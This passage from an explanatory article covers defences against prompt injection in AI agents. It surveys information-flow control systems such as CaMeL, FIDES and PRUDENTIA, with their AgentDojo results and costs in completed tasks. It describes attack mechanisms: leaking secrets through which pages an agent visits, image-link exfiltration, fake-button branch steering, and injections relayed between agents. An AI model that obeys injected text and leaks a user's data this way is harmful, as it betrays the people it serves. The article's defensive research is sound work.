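An agent that must make 40 choices to leak a key may make mistakes. If it picks the right page 98% of the time, it gets all 40 right in only about 45% of attempts (0.98⁴⁰). But many secrets are much smaller than a key. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker with 10,000 indexed pages can learn it from one visit. An attacker needs only two pages and one visit to learn whether a company plans to buy a competitor.

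Rehberger suggests two ways to make the channel harder to use. ChatGPT could cache each page for a few minutes, so that repeat requests during that time don't reach the attacker's server, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

These measures help more if the attacker can't see the order of the visits. An attacker who can see the order and has 64 pages needs only six more visits to get the key, 46 instead of 40, because the agent still has 64 choices for the first visit, 63 for the second and so on. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent visited. Each page then carries at most one bit, so 64 pages can carry at most 64 bits in a session. An attacker can overcome both limits by preparing a separate set of 64 pages for each of the 40 steps, but this requires 2,560 indexed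 pages.

Limiting the number of automatic visits is more direct. An agent allowed five visits, each to one of 64 pages, can leak at most about 30 bits. However, a research agent may need to open hundreds of pages, so a designer might apply the limit only after the agent has read something private.

Since June 2026 OpenAI has offered a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data. An injection can still make an answer wrong, for instance through a cached page or an uploaded file. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and says it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison likes the design but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

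### Labels that follow the data

Email tools need a rule about recipients, but data may leak even when the recipient is safe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could include images from outside websites, which loaded when the user opened the message. A prompt-injected agent could put a download link for one of the user's files in an image's address, giving an attacker access to the file. Willison mentions no fix, but designers can prevent this leak by not loading outside images in messages an agent has written.

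A more general approach is information-flow control, which labels each piece of data by its origin and sensitivity. The software copies the labels to anything derived from that data and checks them before each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, traces the idea to 1970s computer security research.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues label data in two ways. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

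A policy can require that an agent's decision to act depends only on trusted data. It can also require that every recipient of a message is allowed to read its contents. The first requirement alone lets a user deliberately share a private document with someone new, but stops an injected email from making the agent do so. The second limits the damage even when an injection controls the message, because the agent can send the document only to people already allowed to read it.

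These rules could easily make an agent useless. Once a language model has read an untrusted email, the email may influence everything the model does next, so the software has to treat all the model's later decisions as untrusted. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, avoid this by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work.

### How CaMeL sends Bob a reminder

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

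1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program. The program gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. CaMeL starts the program, gets the email and labels it untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. CaMeL labels the address untrusted too, because it came from the email.
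4. Before sending the reminder, CaMeL checks the address against the user's policy. If it belongs to a known, trusted contact, CaMeL sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

An injection in the email can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. But the injection might make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL's check in the last step catches the false address. A design Willison proposed in 2023, with the same two models but no labels, would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

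CaMeL's planning model writes its program in advance, whereas FIDES's planning model can adjust its plan as it works. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the text. If the planning model needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a second model can read the email and answer yes or no. An injection may make that answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. The planning model can also choose to read the full text, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

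### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against an agent using FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successful attacks.

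The benchmark's attacks use certain data fields, and the researchers labelled all of them as untrusted. An organisation that installs such a system has to decide which data to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from, and a wrong label can let an attack through.

The checks also stopped the agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

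| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The checks often block these tasks because prompt injections work the same way. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary tool calls, which a better model can avoid. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

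*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on the banking tasks. An organisation that turned the checks off to finish more tasks would lose the protection against the false address for Bob. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task performance from defences of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo, though the table shows larger losses in some environments.

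### Leaks that the labels miss

FIDES checks the data inside a tool call but not what the choice of call reveals. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of calls may still learn a limited amount, for example from which web pages the agent chooses to visit. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every action an outsider can see once the agent has read a secret, which they considered too restrictive.

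*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with a newer tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 scenarios where data influenced an action only through a decision, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed 3. In 140 scenarios where the data had no influence, FIDES raised false alarms in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. NeuroTaint did worse when several sources covered the same topic, raising false alarms in all 14 harmless scenarios, while FIDES did so in 9. The comparison comes from NeuroTaint's own developers.

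Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, if a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is above some amount, CaMeL labels the variable as secret when the program changes it but not when the program leaves it alone, although the unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. Second, the software that reruns a program after a failure can leak secrets. Whether CaMeL blocks a run can depend on one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated runs can collect the whole secret bit by bit.

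Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, instead of patching CaMeL. The language labels every value at every step. A computer has checked their proof that programs in LLMbda don't leak labelled data, even when an agent writes new code as it runs. Like most such proofs, this one doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against their agent, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

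Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies on what data they could send. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

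Multi-CaMeL repairs the gap in CaMeL by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly with the strongest models. Ordinary CaMeL provided most of the protection on this benchmark, though an attacker who knows about the gap could target it.

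When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its planning model has to prepare branches for different things the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this by using a fake button to steer the agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which uses an approved map of each website to tell its functions apart, so it can allow one function and block another. A domain allowlist can't do this. COBRA still can't check the meaning of free text, such as the body of an email.

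CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so it may find a forbidden step only after completing most of the task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole plan before any tool runs, for example to make sure that no message can go to an untrusted recipient. If it finds a violation, it describes the faulty sequence to the planning model, which can try again. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it leaves checks that depend on actual values to CaMeL.

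### Compared with asking the user

A designer can instead have the agent ask the user before it sends anything. This approach needs no crawler, labels or policies, but it depends on the user's judgement.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only public addresses | The agent can't add a secret to an address it opens automatically | Running a crawler; warnings about new or private pages | The choice among public pages; leaks through other tools |
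| Open only addresses from the user or a search | The agent can't open an address it has composed | The agent can't follow links on a page | The choice among search results; addresses in pasted text |
| Information-flow control | The agent can't make a call that breaks the policy, if the labels and tracking are correct | Fewer completed tasks; work on labels and policies | The choice of calls; data with the wrong label |
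| Ask the user | Nothing leaves without the user's approval | Time and attention | Anything the user approves by mistake |

In an August 2026 test that Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Information-flow control can reduce how often an agent asks for approval, since it needs to ask only when a call fails the policy check. When Kolluri and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed, while FIDES, which uses information-flow control, needed 18.8.

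Kolluri and colleagues also built a successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, which tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. This comparison is fairer than the earlier completion rates, which compared protected agents working alone with unprotected ones that would need a person to watch them.

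PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of an action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten separate calls. Wrongly trusting an email does more harm than wrongly approving one call, because an injection in the email can influence all the calls that follow. PRUDENTIA does not offer the same shortcut for making secrets public, since whether someone may share a secret usually depends on the situation.

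Their figures assume that the user makes the right decision each time. To decide well, the user needs to see what the agent is about to send, who will receive it and where the recipient's address came from. That information should come from the labels, which an attacker can't change, rather than from the agent's explanation, which an injection may have shaped. If the user typed the recipient's address and chose the attachment, an email tool could send the message without asking. If the address came from a stranger's email, the tool should show the user the address, its origin and the attachment before sending the message.
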